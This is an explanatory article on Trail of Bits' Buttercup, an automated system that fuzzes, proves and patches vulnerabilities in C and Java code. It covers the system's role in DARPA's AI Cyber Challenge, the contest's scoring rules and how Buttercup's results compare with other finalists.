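# Buttercup: Trail of Bits' automated system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

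## The contest Buttercup was built for

Buttercup is a program that searches open-source software written in C or Java for security flaws, proves each flaw with an input that makes the software crash, and then writes and tests a repair, without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US government research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. DARPA announced the result on August 8, 2025, in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Buttercup came second of seven finalists and won $3 million. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million, and the security company Theori won the third prize of $1.5 million.

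### Vulnerabilities, fuzzing and proof

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its developers did not intend. For example, a program that opens image files might reserve memory based on the picture width recorded in each file. If the program never checks that width against the data that follows, a file with a false width can make it write past the end of the reserved memory and overwrite whatever is next to it. Often the program just crashes, but a skilled attacker may be able to choose what to overwrite and so take control of the machine.

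Such flaws rarely show up in ordinary use, because ordinary files are well formed. Fuzzing provokes them by running the program on many generated inputs and recording which ones make it crash or misbehave. The tool that does this, called a fuzzer, starts with a few inputs called seeds, such as valid images, and mutates them by flipping bits, cutting pieces out and splicing others in. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to a growing collection, called the corpus, for further mutation. Seeds matter a good deal because random changes to random bytes will almost never produce, for example, a valid compressed file.

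Fuzzers need two kinds of helper code. The first is a harness, a small program that a developer writes to feed the fuzzer's strings of bytes into one part of the software under test. An image library, for example, needs a harness because its functions run only when another program calls them. Code that no harness reaches stays untested. The second is a sanitizer, checking code that the compiler builds into the program. Many memory errors do no visible harm when they happen, but with a sanitizer, the program stops with an error report as soon as it reads or writes out of bounds.

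In the contest, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) was an input that reproducibly triggered a vulnerability. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required teams in the final to submit the input with the names of the harness and sanitizer, and the organizers ran it again to confirm the crash. A PoV establishes that the flaw is real and that data from outside can reach it, but it is not a working attack, and the contest did not require one.

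The rules also defined "vulnerability" more narrowly than most security engineers would. A flaw counted only if an input passed through a harness caused a crash. This included more than memory errors, because Java sanitizers also raise an error when, for instance, an input makes the program run an attacker's command. It excluded weaknesses that never cause a crash, such as poor encryption settings.

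### From 42 entrants to seven finalists

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, such systems attacked and repaired simplified programs on an artificial testbed, according to Team Atlanta's *ATLANTIS* (2025). Trail of Bits entered that contest too, with a system named Cyberdyne. For AIxCC, DARPA replaced the artificial programs with real open-source software and gave the teams access to commercial language models.

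In March 2024, DARPA awarded $1 million each to seven small businesses, including Trail of Bits, to develop their systems (DARPA, 2024). Nineteen Trail of Bits engineers built the first version of Buttercup in three months and submitted it in mid-July for the semifinal (Trail of Bits, 2024). For each semifinal challenge, a system had four hours and $100 to spend on language model queries.

The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention. DARPA (2024) based its challenges on five well-known projects (the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, Jenkins and Apache Tika) and planted vulnerabilities in them. Together the entrants found 22 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 15. The top seven teams, including Trail of Bits, each received $2 million and a place in the final, on condition that they release their systems as open source afterwards.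 According to Trail of Bits (2024), Buttercup was the first system to patch six of the bugs and the first to discover three, though the public leaderboard showed only these firsts, not full scores.

Sources usually give the number of entrants as 42, but Trail of Bits mentioned 39 competing teams after the semifinal, and DARPA mentioned nearly 40 systems. Most likely, a few registered teams never submitted a working system.

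The semifinal had also exposed two faults in the contest's design, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*. First, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had produced its own PoV for the same flaw, which handicapped systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The organizers dropped this requirement for the final. Second, every project needed its own engineering work before a system could build it, so for the final the organizers adopted the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, in which every project builds and runs its harnesses in the same way. *SoK* is the most detailed account of the contest and draws on the organizers' database; several of its authors competed in the final, many of them for Team Atlanta.

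Resources grew as well. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The language model budget came to about $1,000 of queries per scored challenge, up from $100 in the semifinal. Teams could now also train their own models and arrange their own servers. Three unscored exhibition rounds between April and June 2025 let them find problems in their systems. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, which Trail of Bits wrote during these rounds, describes a plan for two challenges in the first round and 15 to 30 in the second, with up to four of the latter running at once.

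The single scored round came next. DARPA had scheduled it to open on June 26, and Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025) reported on July 2 that it had begun. Once it opened, teams had no access to their own servers, so they could not restart a stalled process or clear a full disk. The systems ran this way for around 143 hours. They could reach the contest's servers, the approved model providers and whatever they needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet. If a system overspent either budget, its later submissions did not count.

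### The tasks and the challenges

Each of the final's four tasks corresponds to a moment in the working life of a software project.

In a full scan, the system receives an entire codebase, as if the developers were about to publish a new release, and has to find and fix vulnerabilities anywhere in it. In a delta scan, it receives a codebase plus one proposed change, and only vulnerabilities that the change introduces or exposes count. An existing bug counts if the change makes it reachable for the first time, for example by switching on a setting.

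The third task was to judge warnings. Static analysis tools inspect source code without running it and list places that look dangerous, but many of their warnings are false. A SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format) report presents such a warning in a standard file format, giving a location in the code and a type of flaw. During the round, the organizers sent out 13 reports, eight valid and five invalid, and each system could answer "correct" or "incorrect".

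The fourth was bundling. A bundle is a claim that some combination of PoV, patch and SARIF report concerns the same vulnerability. Maintainers of busy projects spend a lot of time working out which reports describe the same bug, and a correct bundle saves them that work.

Patches had to meet stricter conditions than PoVs. A patch had to apply cleanly, build, and leave the project's functional tests passing, and it could not alter the harness or the tests. It also had to stop every PoV for the vulnerability that any team or the organizers had produced, so a patch that only filtered out one crashing input would usually fail. DARPA listed some tricks as grounds for disqualification, such as deleting every instruction that frees memory to fix a bug in which a program frees the same memory twice.

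Published counts of the final's challenges can appear to disagree because the systems received 53 but only 48 were scored. The other five had no harness and were included for research. The scored challenges consisted of 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. Zhang and colleagues trace them to 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, ranging from an image-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code to the network analyzer Wireshark with 4.9 million.

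DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the award ceremony, put the number of planted vulnerabilities at 70, of which the teams together had found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organizers later recounted and arrived at 63 (40 in C and 23 in Java), the figure that Zhang and colleagues also use. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%. DARPA corrected its announcement, but two errors remain. One sentence calls the 63 vulnerabilities "challenges", and another gives 68% as the share patched among those the teams had identified. The teams patched 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80% of the 54 they identified.

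Some challenges contained no planted vulnerability. The organizers included them hoping the systems would find zero-days (real flaws unknown to the software's maintainers). A zero-day scored like any other vulnerability if a harness could reach it.

### How the points worked

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. Each of those followed one formula:

challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (PoV points + patch points + SARIF points + bundle points)

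A PoV that reproduced its crash had a base value of 2 points, a successful patch 6, and a correct verdict on a SARIF report 1. A time factor then reduced each of these:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A submission earned its full value at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline. The organizers timed SARIF verdicts from when they sent out the report.

A bundle's score did not depend directly on when it was submitted. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half their combined score. Correctly linking a SARIF report as well added 3 points, so the maximum for a bundle was 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. A SARIF report correctly linked to only a PoV earned 1 point, and one correctly linked to only a patch earned 2.

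A bundle's value became negative if any of its pairings was wrong. Zhang and colleagues put the worst case at −7, but under the formula in DARPA's guide the SARIF part drops to zero if any pairing is wrong, so the lowest possible value is −4. A team lost at most 1 point for bundling a PoV with a patch that fixed nothing, because the failed patch had a value of zero. It could lose the full 4 points only by bundling a good PoV with a good patch for a different bug.

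The accuracy multiplier depends on r, the share of a team's counted submissions on the challenge that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours, and a system finds one vulnerability, patches it and bundles the two correctly.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV at hour 3 | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch at hour 6 | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
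| Bundle of the two | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) | 3.125 |
| Total | | 9.375 |

If the team also makes one wrong submission, such as a PoV that does not reproduce, three of its four submissions are accurate. Then r is 0.75, and the multiplier is 1 − 0.25^4, or about 0.996. The mistake lowers the team's score by less than 0.04 points.

In this example, the patch earns 4.5 points directly and 2.25 through the bundle, 72% of the total. Even a last-minute patch (3 points) was worth more than an instant PoV (2). Zhang and colleagues explain the weights by the developer time that each kind of submission saves, since a patch fixes a problem that a PoV only proves exists. Speed mattered too, but a submission made before the deadline kept at least half its value. Bundling could add up to 50% to the points for work a team had already done, and the risk was small for a system that wrote each patch in response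 to a particular PoV, since the pairing was already known.

A team lost about 6% of its score on a challenge if half of its submissions were wrong, and about 13% if 60% were wrong. The penalty then rose steeply, to 41% at 80% wrong and 66% at 90%. Submitting a second PoV for the same bug did not reduce accuracy, but only the last one scored, and it was worth less because it came later. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not affect accuracy either, since developers routinely go through several such attempts. A redundant patch did count as inaccurate, so a system that sent a new patch for every crash, without working out which crashes shared a cause, could lower its own multiplier even if the patches worked.

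## How Buttercup finds vulnerabilities and writes patches

Michael Brown and Ian Smith, who designed Buttercup, began by dividing the contest's problem into five or six smaller ones and choosing the best available technique for each. Brown explained the reasoning on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Language models make inputs for the fuzzer and write patches. Conventional tools run the fuzzer, index the source code, build and test the software, and schedule the work.

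This split follows from what Brown thought each kind of tool did badly. He thought language models usually fail when asked to read code and name an input that will crash it, and are not much better at finding one that reaches a given point in the program. Fuzzers do both well, but slowly, and the final allowed only 12 hours for a full scan and 6 for a delta scan. For patching, no conventional tool was much good at writing repairs, so a language model had little to compete with.

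The same thinking led the team to cheaper models. Trail of Bits states on its project page, *Buttercup*, that it used "exclusively non-reasoning LLMs". A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes time and costs money. Much of that text breaks the task down, which Brown and Smith had already done by hand. Each query covers one small task, includes the relevant code, and produces something a tool can check. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team believed that mid-tier models would be enough for problems of that size. The date of the design also mattered. Brown recalls that the team was still using GPT-3.5 when it started, at a time when models seldom called tools and reasoning models had not come out. The team later rewrote Buttercup almost from scratch for the final but kept the overall design, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025),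 slides from a talk given the day after the award.

### Fuzzing

Buttercup starts when it receives a repository in the OSS-Fuzz format. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!*, it builds the project both without sanitizers and with several different ones, because each sanitizer detects a different class of errors.

Processes called fuzzer bots then search for crashes. Each bot picks one of the project's harnesses, runs a short campaign on it with libFuzzer (for C) or Jazzer (for Java), and then picks again. Short campaigns make sense for a project like Wireshark, which has 47 harnesses, because nobody knows beforehand which of them will lead to a flaw. Buttercup probably ran several hundred bots at once, based on a comparison with another team in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). Each bot keeps its useful inputs in a local corpus, and merger bots copy them into a shared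 one so the other bots can start from them. When an input triggers a sanitizer, crashes the program or runs past the time limit, Buttercup records it as a PoV.

Buttercup's choice of sanitizers decided one challenge in the final. The code of dav1d, a decoder for the AV1 video format, contained a signed integer overflow, a calculation whose result was too large for the memory set aside for it. The C language does not define what happens next, and a program often continues with a wrong number. AddressSanitizer, which watches for bad memory accesses, does not detect this, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does. Zhang and colleagues found that only Buttercup handled the flaw, although an ordinary fuzzer could trigger it without a language model once the program was built with the right sanitizer.

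The rest of the fuzzing setup is standard. Buttercup added no fuzzers to the two that OSS-Fuzz supplies and, unlike five of the other finalists, brought no seeds gathered before the contest. It also cannot write harnesses. According to the instructions that accompany the code, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)*, it can search only projects that build successfully and already have harnesses.

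### The seed generator

A fuzzer can spend hours on inputs that the program rejects almost immediately. Buttercup's seed generator uses language models to produce inputs that get further into the program, and it has three tasks.

The "init" task produces starting seeds. The model reads a harness and the code around it, works out what kind of input the program expects, and writes inputs of that kind. The "explore" task runs later, when the fuzzer is no longer reaching new code. It picks a function at the edge of what the fuzzer has covered and prompts the model for inputs that reach it.

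In the "vuln discovery" task, the model forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong in the code, writes an input to trigger the flaw directly, and tries again if nothing happens. Buttercup lets the model choose where to look, whereas several rivals first compiled a list of suspicious places in the code. The model receives source code, guidance on common types of flaws and, in a delta scan, the proposed change. Trail of Bits describes this as the most expensive of the three tasks. Failed inputs go into the fuzzer's corpus, because one that almost triggers a flaw may need only a small mutation to succeed.

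In all three tasks, the model writes a Python script that Buttercup runs to generate the input. This helps because many formats contain parts that depend on each other. For example, a record may begin with its own length, or a file may end with a checksum of everything before it. Changing one byte at random usually breaks such a relation, and the program rejects the result. A language model often miscounts bytes when it writes them out directly. In a script, it only has to specify how the parts are related, and Python computes the length, checksum or compressed data exactly.

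Models can also produce known kinds of dangerous input. In a path traversal attack, a file name such as "../../settings" makes a program read or write outside the folder it is supposed to use. A fuzzer is very unlikely to assemble that string inside a valid archive by chance, but a model was trained on many examples of it. Trail of Bits says the generated seeds help with path traversal and with SQL injection, in which input text inserts commands into a database query.

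Zhang and colleagues measured how far fuzzing gets without such help. They ran a parallel fuzzer three times on each harness that led to a planted vulnerability, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. It found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They attribute the gap to several factors, including that the Java inputs had to satisfy stricter formats such as XML, that the stock seeds for Java projects were worse, and that many of the Java flaws were endless loops or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The seven finalists together found 22 vulnerabilities that this fuzzer had missed, 14 of them in Java, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the difference. This suggests that models were better at finding crashing inputs than Brown had assumed. The contribution of Buttercup's own seed generator is harder to determine, because the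 teams' logs were incomplete and their systems mixed several techniques.

The fuzzer and all the finalists missed two flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Triggering them required working through encryption and encoding steps, where the models kept making mistakes.

### The program model

The seed generator and the patcher both need the relevant code, but a project with hundreds of thousands of lines does not fit into a query. Buttercup therefore builds a searchable index, which Trail of Bits calls the program model. Tree-sitter, a parsing tool, splits each source file into its grammatical parts, which identifies where each function begins and ends. CodeQuery, a code search tool, finds definitions and the connections between them. The language models can then look up the definitions of unfamiliar functions and data types as they work.

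This index describes the source code, not how the program behaves when it runs. Some rivals gave their models a debugger or a record of which lines a given input had executed. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither Buttercup's patcher nor its vulnerability discovery task had either of these. Both had to infer the program's behavior from its source code, though the patcher could also use crash reports.

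### The patcher

Brown calls the patcher the project's biggest success. It consists of fewer than 6,000 lines of Python and divides the work among seven agents, here meaning language models with their own instructions and, in some cases, tools. Trail of Bits gives the number without listing them, and its talk groups them under three job titles: software engineer, security engineer and quality engineer. Zhang and colleagues name five roles:

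| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | Works out which mistake in the code led to the crash |
| Strategy | Decides how to repair it |
| Patch creation | Writes the new code |
| Context retrieval | Looks up functions and types that the other agents need |
| Reflection | Examines failed attempts and suggests what to do differently |

Buttercup's separate step for root cause analysis guards against a common weakness in repair agents. Gabani, Schloegel and colleagues (2026) write that without strong evidence of where a bug originates, these agents tend to make shallow edits that suppress the failure without fixing the defect. Buttercup's analysis can use up to 15 variants of a PoV. If several different inputs crash the program in different places, whatever they have in common is more likely to be the cause.

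Unless there is an error, ordinary program code passes work from one agent to the next and decides what each receives. Trail of Bits chose this design for more control over the process. A language model chooses the next step only after an error, when the right response is hard to decide in advance.

The patch creation agent receives pieces of code, each with an identifier and a file path, and returns the old and new code for each piece it changes. A conventional program can then find the old code in the file and replace it. The contest required patches in the unified diff format, but the agent does not write the patch file itself. The format includes line numbers and line counts, which language models often get wrong, and one wrong count can make an otherwise good patch unusable. With this method, Buttercup scored with both a one-line patch and a patch of over 300 lines, which Trail of Bits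 (2025) reports was the largest in the contest.

Buttercup then builds the patched project, runs up to 15 PoV variants for each sanitizer, and runs the project's own tests. If any of these steps fails, the reflection agent examines the result and the patcher tries again. A compiler error may only mean the model needs to look up a type, but if a PoV still crashes the program, the diagnosis may have been wrong. Buttercup also varies the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, which makes repeated attempts less alike.

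Buttercup cannot start on a patch without a PoV, and Trail of Bits never submitted a patch for a flaw that Buttercup had not triggered. Other teams had the same limitation, and four of the flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unpatched because no system had triggered them.

The patcher succeeded more often than Brown had expected. He thinks it helped that the contest used open-source projects, whose code was already in the models' training data. The same models would have less relevant training data for private code.

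### Which models did the work

The published information on Buttercup's models is hard to reconcile. The team said in its talk that the patcher's preferred model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Yet by Zhang and colleagues' figures, Buttercup spent about $21,100 on language models in the final, of which about $20,600 went to Anthropic and only about $600 to OpenAI (the amounts are rounded). DARPA's Andrew Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, lists Buttercup's top three models as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only Anthropic model of the three, so almost all the money must have gone to it. That model has an optional reasoning mode, which the team must have left off if it really used no reasoning.

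The seed generator is the most likely explanation. Its vuln discovery task was expensive and could run before Buttercup had found anything, while the patcher had to wait for a crash. If that task used Claude, it could account for most of the bill even if GPT-4.1 wrote most of the patches. But Zhang and colleagues list both GPT and Claude models for the patcher, so Claude may also have written some patches, perhaps after GPT-4.1 had failed. The spending figures are broken down by company, so they don't show how much each component spent. Buttercup made over 100,000 requests in total, at an average cost of at most 21 cents each.

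### A hypothetical bug, from seed to patch

Suppose a C library reads a simple image format. Each file has a header with a checksum, an optional palette (a list of colors), and compressed pixels. The palette begins with a two-byte count of its colors. The library copies that many colors into memory reserved for 256, without checking the count.

The program rejects random bytes because the header's checksum is wrong. In the init task, the model reads the harness and writes a script that builds valid files with a correct checksum and properly compressed pixels. None of these files has a palette, so the fuzzer never reaches the palette code. The explore task then selects the function that reads palettes, and the model looks up that function's source and writes a script that adds a 16-color palette.

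The fuzzer can do the rest without help. It flips one bit in the count, which turns 16 into 272. The library starts copying 272 colors into a buffer with room for 256, and AddressSanitizer stops it at the first out-of-bounds write. Other mutations produce more crashing files, including one that crashes the library while it loads a thumbnail that has its own palette. Buttercup groups the crashes and sends them to the patcher.

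The first patch checks the count in the function that loads the main image. The patched library builds and no longer crashes on the original file, but it still crashes on the thumbnail file. The reflection agent examines this failure, and a new diagnosis shows that the main image and the thumbnail use the same copying function. The second patch puts the check in that function and rejects any palette with more than 256 colors. With this patch, the library builds, no PoV crashes it, and the project's tests pass, so Buttercup accepts the patch.

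The patch could still be wrong. If a rare variant of the format allows 1,024 colors, the patched library will reject valid files, and the correct fix would have been to reserve more memory. Buttercup can't detect this mistake if none of the project's tests includes such a file.

Real patches often go wrong like this. Zhang and colleagues gave known PoVs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of those 53. A second, simpler agent did worse. A common mistake was to limit how many times an endless loop could repeat without fixing what made it endless. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

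Buttercup's patch accuracy in the final was 79.2%. This cannot be compared directly with the Claude Code result, because the contest's scoring counted redundant patches as inaccurate and relied mainly on PoVs and tests to catch bad patches. Two other finalists briefly fuzzed certain patched programs again, and three asked a language model to judge whether a patch was sound, but Buttercup did neither. More fuzzing would not have exposed the palette mistake, since the patched library never crashes, but a model that knew the image format might have caught it.

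## What Buttercup submitted and why it came second

### Deciding what to submit

Fuzzing can produce hundreds of crashing inputs for one flaw, and the contest's rules penalized redundant patches, so Buttercup sorts its PoVs. According to Trail of Bits' talk, it first discards any PoV whose stack trace (the list of functions running when the program crashed) it has already seen. It then groups PoVs with similar stack traces, assuming they come from the same flaw. If a patch for one group also stops the PoVs in another, Buttercup merges the groups and rebuilds the bundles.

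Each new PoV also makes Buttercup recalculate the smallest set of patches that stops every PoV it has. Suppose one patch stops crashes A and B, and a second stops crash C. Buttercup submits both. If it later writes a patch that stops A, B, C and a new crash D, that patch alone is the smallest set, and Buttercup submits it at once. The new patch may be the best of the three, but Zhang and colleagues note that it can also count as redundant. Team Atlanta avoided this risk by considering only the PoVs that no earlier patch covered, and another finalist, Shellphish, waited at least an hour before submitting any patch.

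Grouping can also mistakenly combine separate flaws. The organizers planted five overflows in one function of the proxy program shadowsocks-libev. The overflows differed only in their line numbers, and some systems grouped them as a single flaw.

Buttercup never patched without a PoV, and it was similarly cautious with SARIF reports. It endorsed a report only if the file, function and line in it matched the stack trace of one of Buttercup's PoVs. Otherwise it gave no answer. Because it never called a report incorrect, it could earn nothing from the five invalid reports among the 13 in the final. It could also miss a valid one if the program crashed far from the faulty line. It judged only one of the 13, correctly, and earned 1.0 points. The finalist 42-b3yond-6ug used a language model to judge the reports, got ten right and earned 9.7 points.

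Trail of Bits described a more aggressive tactic shortly before the result. A patch had to stop every team's PoVs, so Buttercup could submit extra ones in the hope of defeating a rival's patch. It is unclear whether any rival lost points this way.

### The scores

Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 of them. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures. Its category scores include the accuracy penalty, and the numbers of vulnerabilities found and patched are calculated from each team's submission counts and accuracy rates.

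| Team | Found | Patched | PoV points | Patch points | SARIF points | Bundle points | Lost to inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
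| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Three teams found exactly 28 vulnerabilities, and their scores differed mostly because of how many they patched. Patches and bundles made up 76% of Buttercup's points. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many vulnerabilities as the winner, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code and finished sixth.

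Theori beat Buttercup narrowly on PoVs and patches and more clearly on SARIF reports. Buttercup led by 15.3 points on bundles, which was enough to put it 8.7 points ahead overall. That margin was less than a team would earn for finding, patching and bundling one vulnerability by the halfway point of a challenge.

### The 90% accuracy figure

Trail of Bits believed that accuracy had been decisive, and it reported that Buttercup was 90% accurate, in one place "greater than 90%". The official scoreboard in Carney's slides gives 89.33%, which corresponds to 67 correct submissions out of 75. The rate varied by type:

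| Submission | Correct | Counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 28 | 31 | 90.3% |
| Patches | 19 | 24 | 79.2% |
| SARIF verdicts | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Bundles | 19 | 19 | 100% |

The bundles, which carried little risk, raise the average from 86% to 90%. On its product page, Trail of Bits attributes the 90% to reproducing every candidate before reporting it. That explains the PoV results better than the patch results, since about a fifth of the patches failed or were redundant.

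Accuracy decided second place, mainly because Theori's was so low. Before penalties, Theori led Buttercup by about 227 points to 220. But 38% of Theori's PoVs and 68% of its patches were wrong or redundant, and it lost 16.3 points as a result. Theori took some of this risk deliberately, allowing itself up to two speculative patches, written without a PoV, for each patch that a PoV had confirmed. According to Team Atlanta, three of Theori's patches without PoVs were correct, which would have earned between 9 and 18 points before any bundling. But speculation probably did not cause all the losses. Zhang and colleagues found that the bad submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, and they suspect that Theori generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

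Buttercup was more careful than the scoring formula required. If 40% of its submissions had been wrong on every challenge, it would have lost less than 6 points and still finished ahead of Theori. It therefore had room to judge more SARIF reports or to try a few patches for flaws it could not trigger.

### Reliability

Trail of Bits rebuilt Buttercup for the final partly to make it more robust, and the three exhibition rounds showed the need for this. Buttercup was the best system in the first round, where it found and patched a flaw in both challenges and spent about $1,000 of a $30,000 budget. In the second round, it failed after three of 18 challenges because of a filename-length problem. When the team later reran that round, Buttercup succeeded on every challenge. In the third round, it found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges.

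Buttercup also seems to have failed during the scored round. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, and Zhang and colleagues report that Buttercup's score stopped rising after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. They classify both as system-wide failures and suspect that the full scan of Wireshark in phase 3 triggered both. They estimate that Wireshark's compiled files needed about 1 TB of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks well.

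The evidence for the stall is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. The scores come from the official database, but teams chose which logs to send to the organizers, and Zhang and colleagues call the Wireshark explanation a hypothesis. Their arithmetic is also unclear. One passage gives 20.9 GB for each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses, which comes to about 1 TB, while another seems to give 20.9 GB for all 47. If the second is right, a system would have filled the disk only by keeping many copies of the build.

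Trail of Bits did not mention a stall in its talk the day after the award or in its post about the result, but DARPA had not released all the logs to the teams by then. The account of the stall therefore comes from Zhang and colleagues, who have a stake in the contest. They include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the competition, but nobody from Trail of Bits. They consulted Michael Brown and sent draft sections to all seven teams. They also report failures in their own teams' systems. Team Atlanta's silently failed on every challenge based on the Java library POI, and Lacrosse's stopped when its main scheduling server ran out of memory.

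Buttercup probably would not have won even without the stall. In Zhang and colleagues' list of planted vulnerabilities, only nine of the 63 are in phases 4 to 7, although one sentence in their text seems to place more of them late in the round. Perfect, immediate results on all nine, with the matching SARIF reports, would have earned about 120 points. Buttercup finished 173 points behind, so it would also have needed most of the points for the six flaws in the Wireshark scan. The stall's effect on second place is harder to judge, but Theori's one additional phase contained only one planted flaw, so the two teams were on fairly equal terms.

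Team Atlanta had planned for failures of this kind by running three bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could crash without stopping the others. It still nearly failed. A few hours before the submission deadline, its engineers noticed that their patcher skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, and that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" into the name of every project in the test they were running.

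### What the points cost

Buttercup spent $39,600 of a possible $135,000, which works out to $181 per point. Team Atlanta spent $263 per point and Theori $151. Trail of Bits presents its figure as evidence that good automated vulnerability discovery does not need huge infrastructure.

Buttercup's early stop makes its cost figures hard to take at face value. Its total is certainly lower than a complete run would have cost. The cost per point may be less distorted, because Buttercup stopped earning points as well as spending money on models. But if few planted flaws remained after phase 3, a full run would have earned fewer points for each additional dollar. On the other hand, servers that sat idle after the stall may have raised the cost per point. Buttercup and Theori, the two leading systems that stalled partway, had the lowest costs per point in the contest, while Team Atlanta paid for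 work in all seven phases.

DARPA publicized a much lower number, an average of about $152 per competition task, where a task is a successful PoV, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, so this average implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' counts, which leave out duplicates, total only about 430. DARPA probably included duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Without duplicates, the average is over $800 for the field and about $590 for Buttercup.

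### Systems that relied more on models

Brown designed Buttercup on the assumption that language models are poor at finding crashing inputs. Theori and Fuzzing Brain instead used models as the main way to find vulnerabilities, with fuzzers in support.

Theori's system starts with a long list of suspected bugs from language models and Infer, a static analysis tool. A model assesses each one, and the system uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own answer as a measure of confidence that takes little compute. For each suspected bug that passes this check, one agent tries to write an input that reaches the suspicious code and another tries to make the code crash. The agents can use a debugger and see which lines an input executed. When they fail, the system gives their attempts to the fuzzer as seeds.

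Trail of Bits estimates that Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its PoVs through direct reasoning by models. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 23 model-based strategies, 10 for PoVs and 13 for patches, running on about 100 virtual machines.

Theori and Fuzzing Brain earned the most from PoVs in Java, with 31.6 and 29.7 points, against 21.3 for Buttercup. But in C, Buttercup earned 31.0 points and the other two earned under 23 each. 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzers and used models only for auxiliary work such as generating seeds, earned 49.1 points in C, close to Team Atlanta's 52.6.

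The Java comparison is more reliable because 22 of the 23 planted Java flaws came in the first two phases, before Buttercup or Theori stalled. It counts against Brown's assumption, at least for programs whose inputs must satisfy complicated formats. But his claim on OpenSSF's podcast was only about models that work from the code alone, whereas Theori's agents could test their guesses and correct them.

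Theori's results also weaken the cost argument for avoiding reasoning models. Two of its three most-used models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, yet it spent $11,500 on models, little more than half of what Buttercup spent. Relying on models did not keep every cost low, however. Fuzzing Brain spent $63,200 on computing, more than three times as much as Buttercup, to find the same number of vulnerabilities.

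Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* gives an example from SQLite, which was not among the final's scored projects. Theori's agents found many crashes there that the organizers had not planted. Most had little security significance, but at least two were significant, and SQLite's developers fixed them on August 5, 2025. One was an overflow in the code that reads zip files, which Theori thinks a fuzzer would be very unlikely to find unless someone had aimed it at that pattern.

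### How much simpler tools could do

The parallel fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities, at least one of which was not planted. The fuzzer's task was much easier because it ran only on harnesses that led to a flaw, while Buttercup had to divide its machines among many projects and harnesses with no information about where the flaws were.

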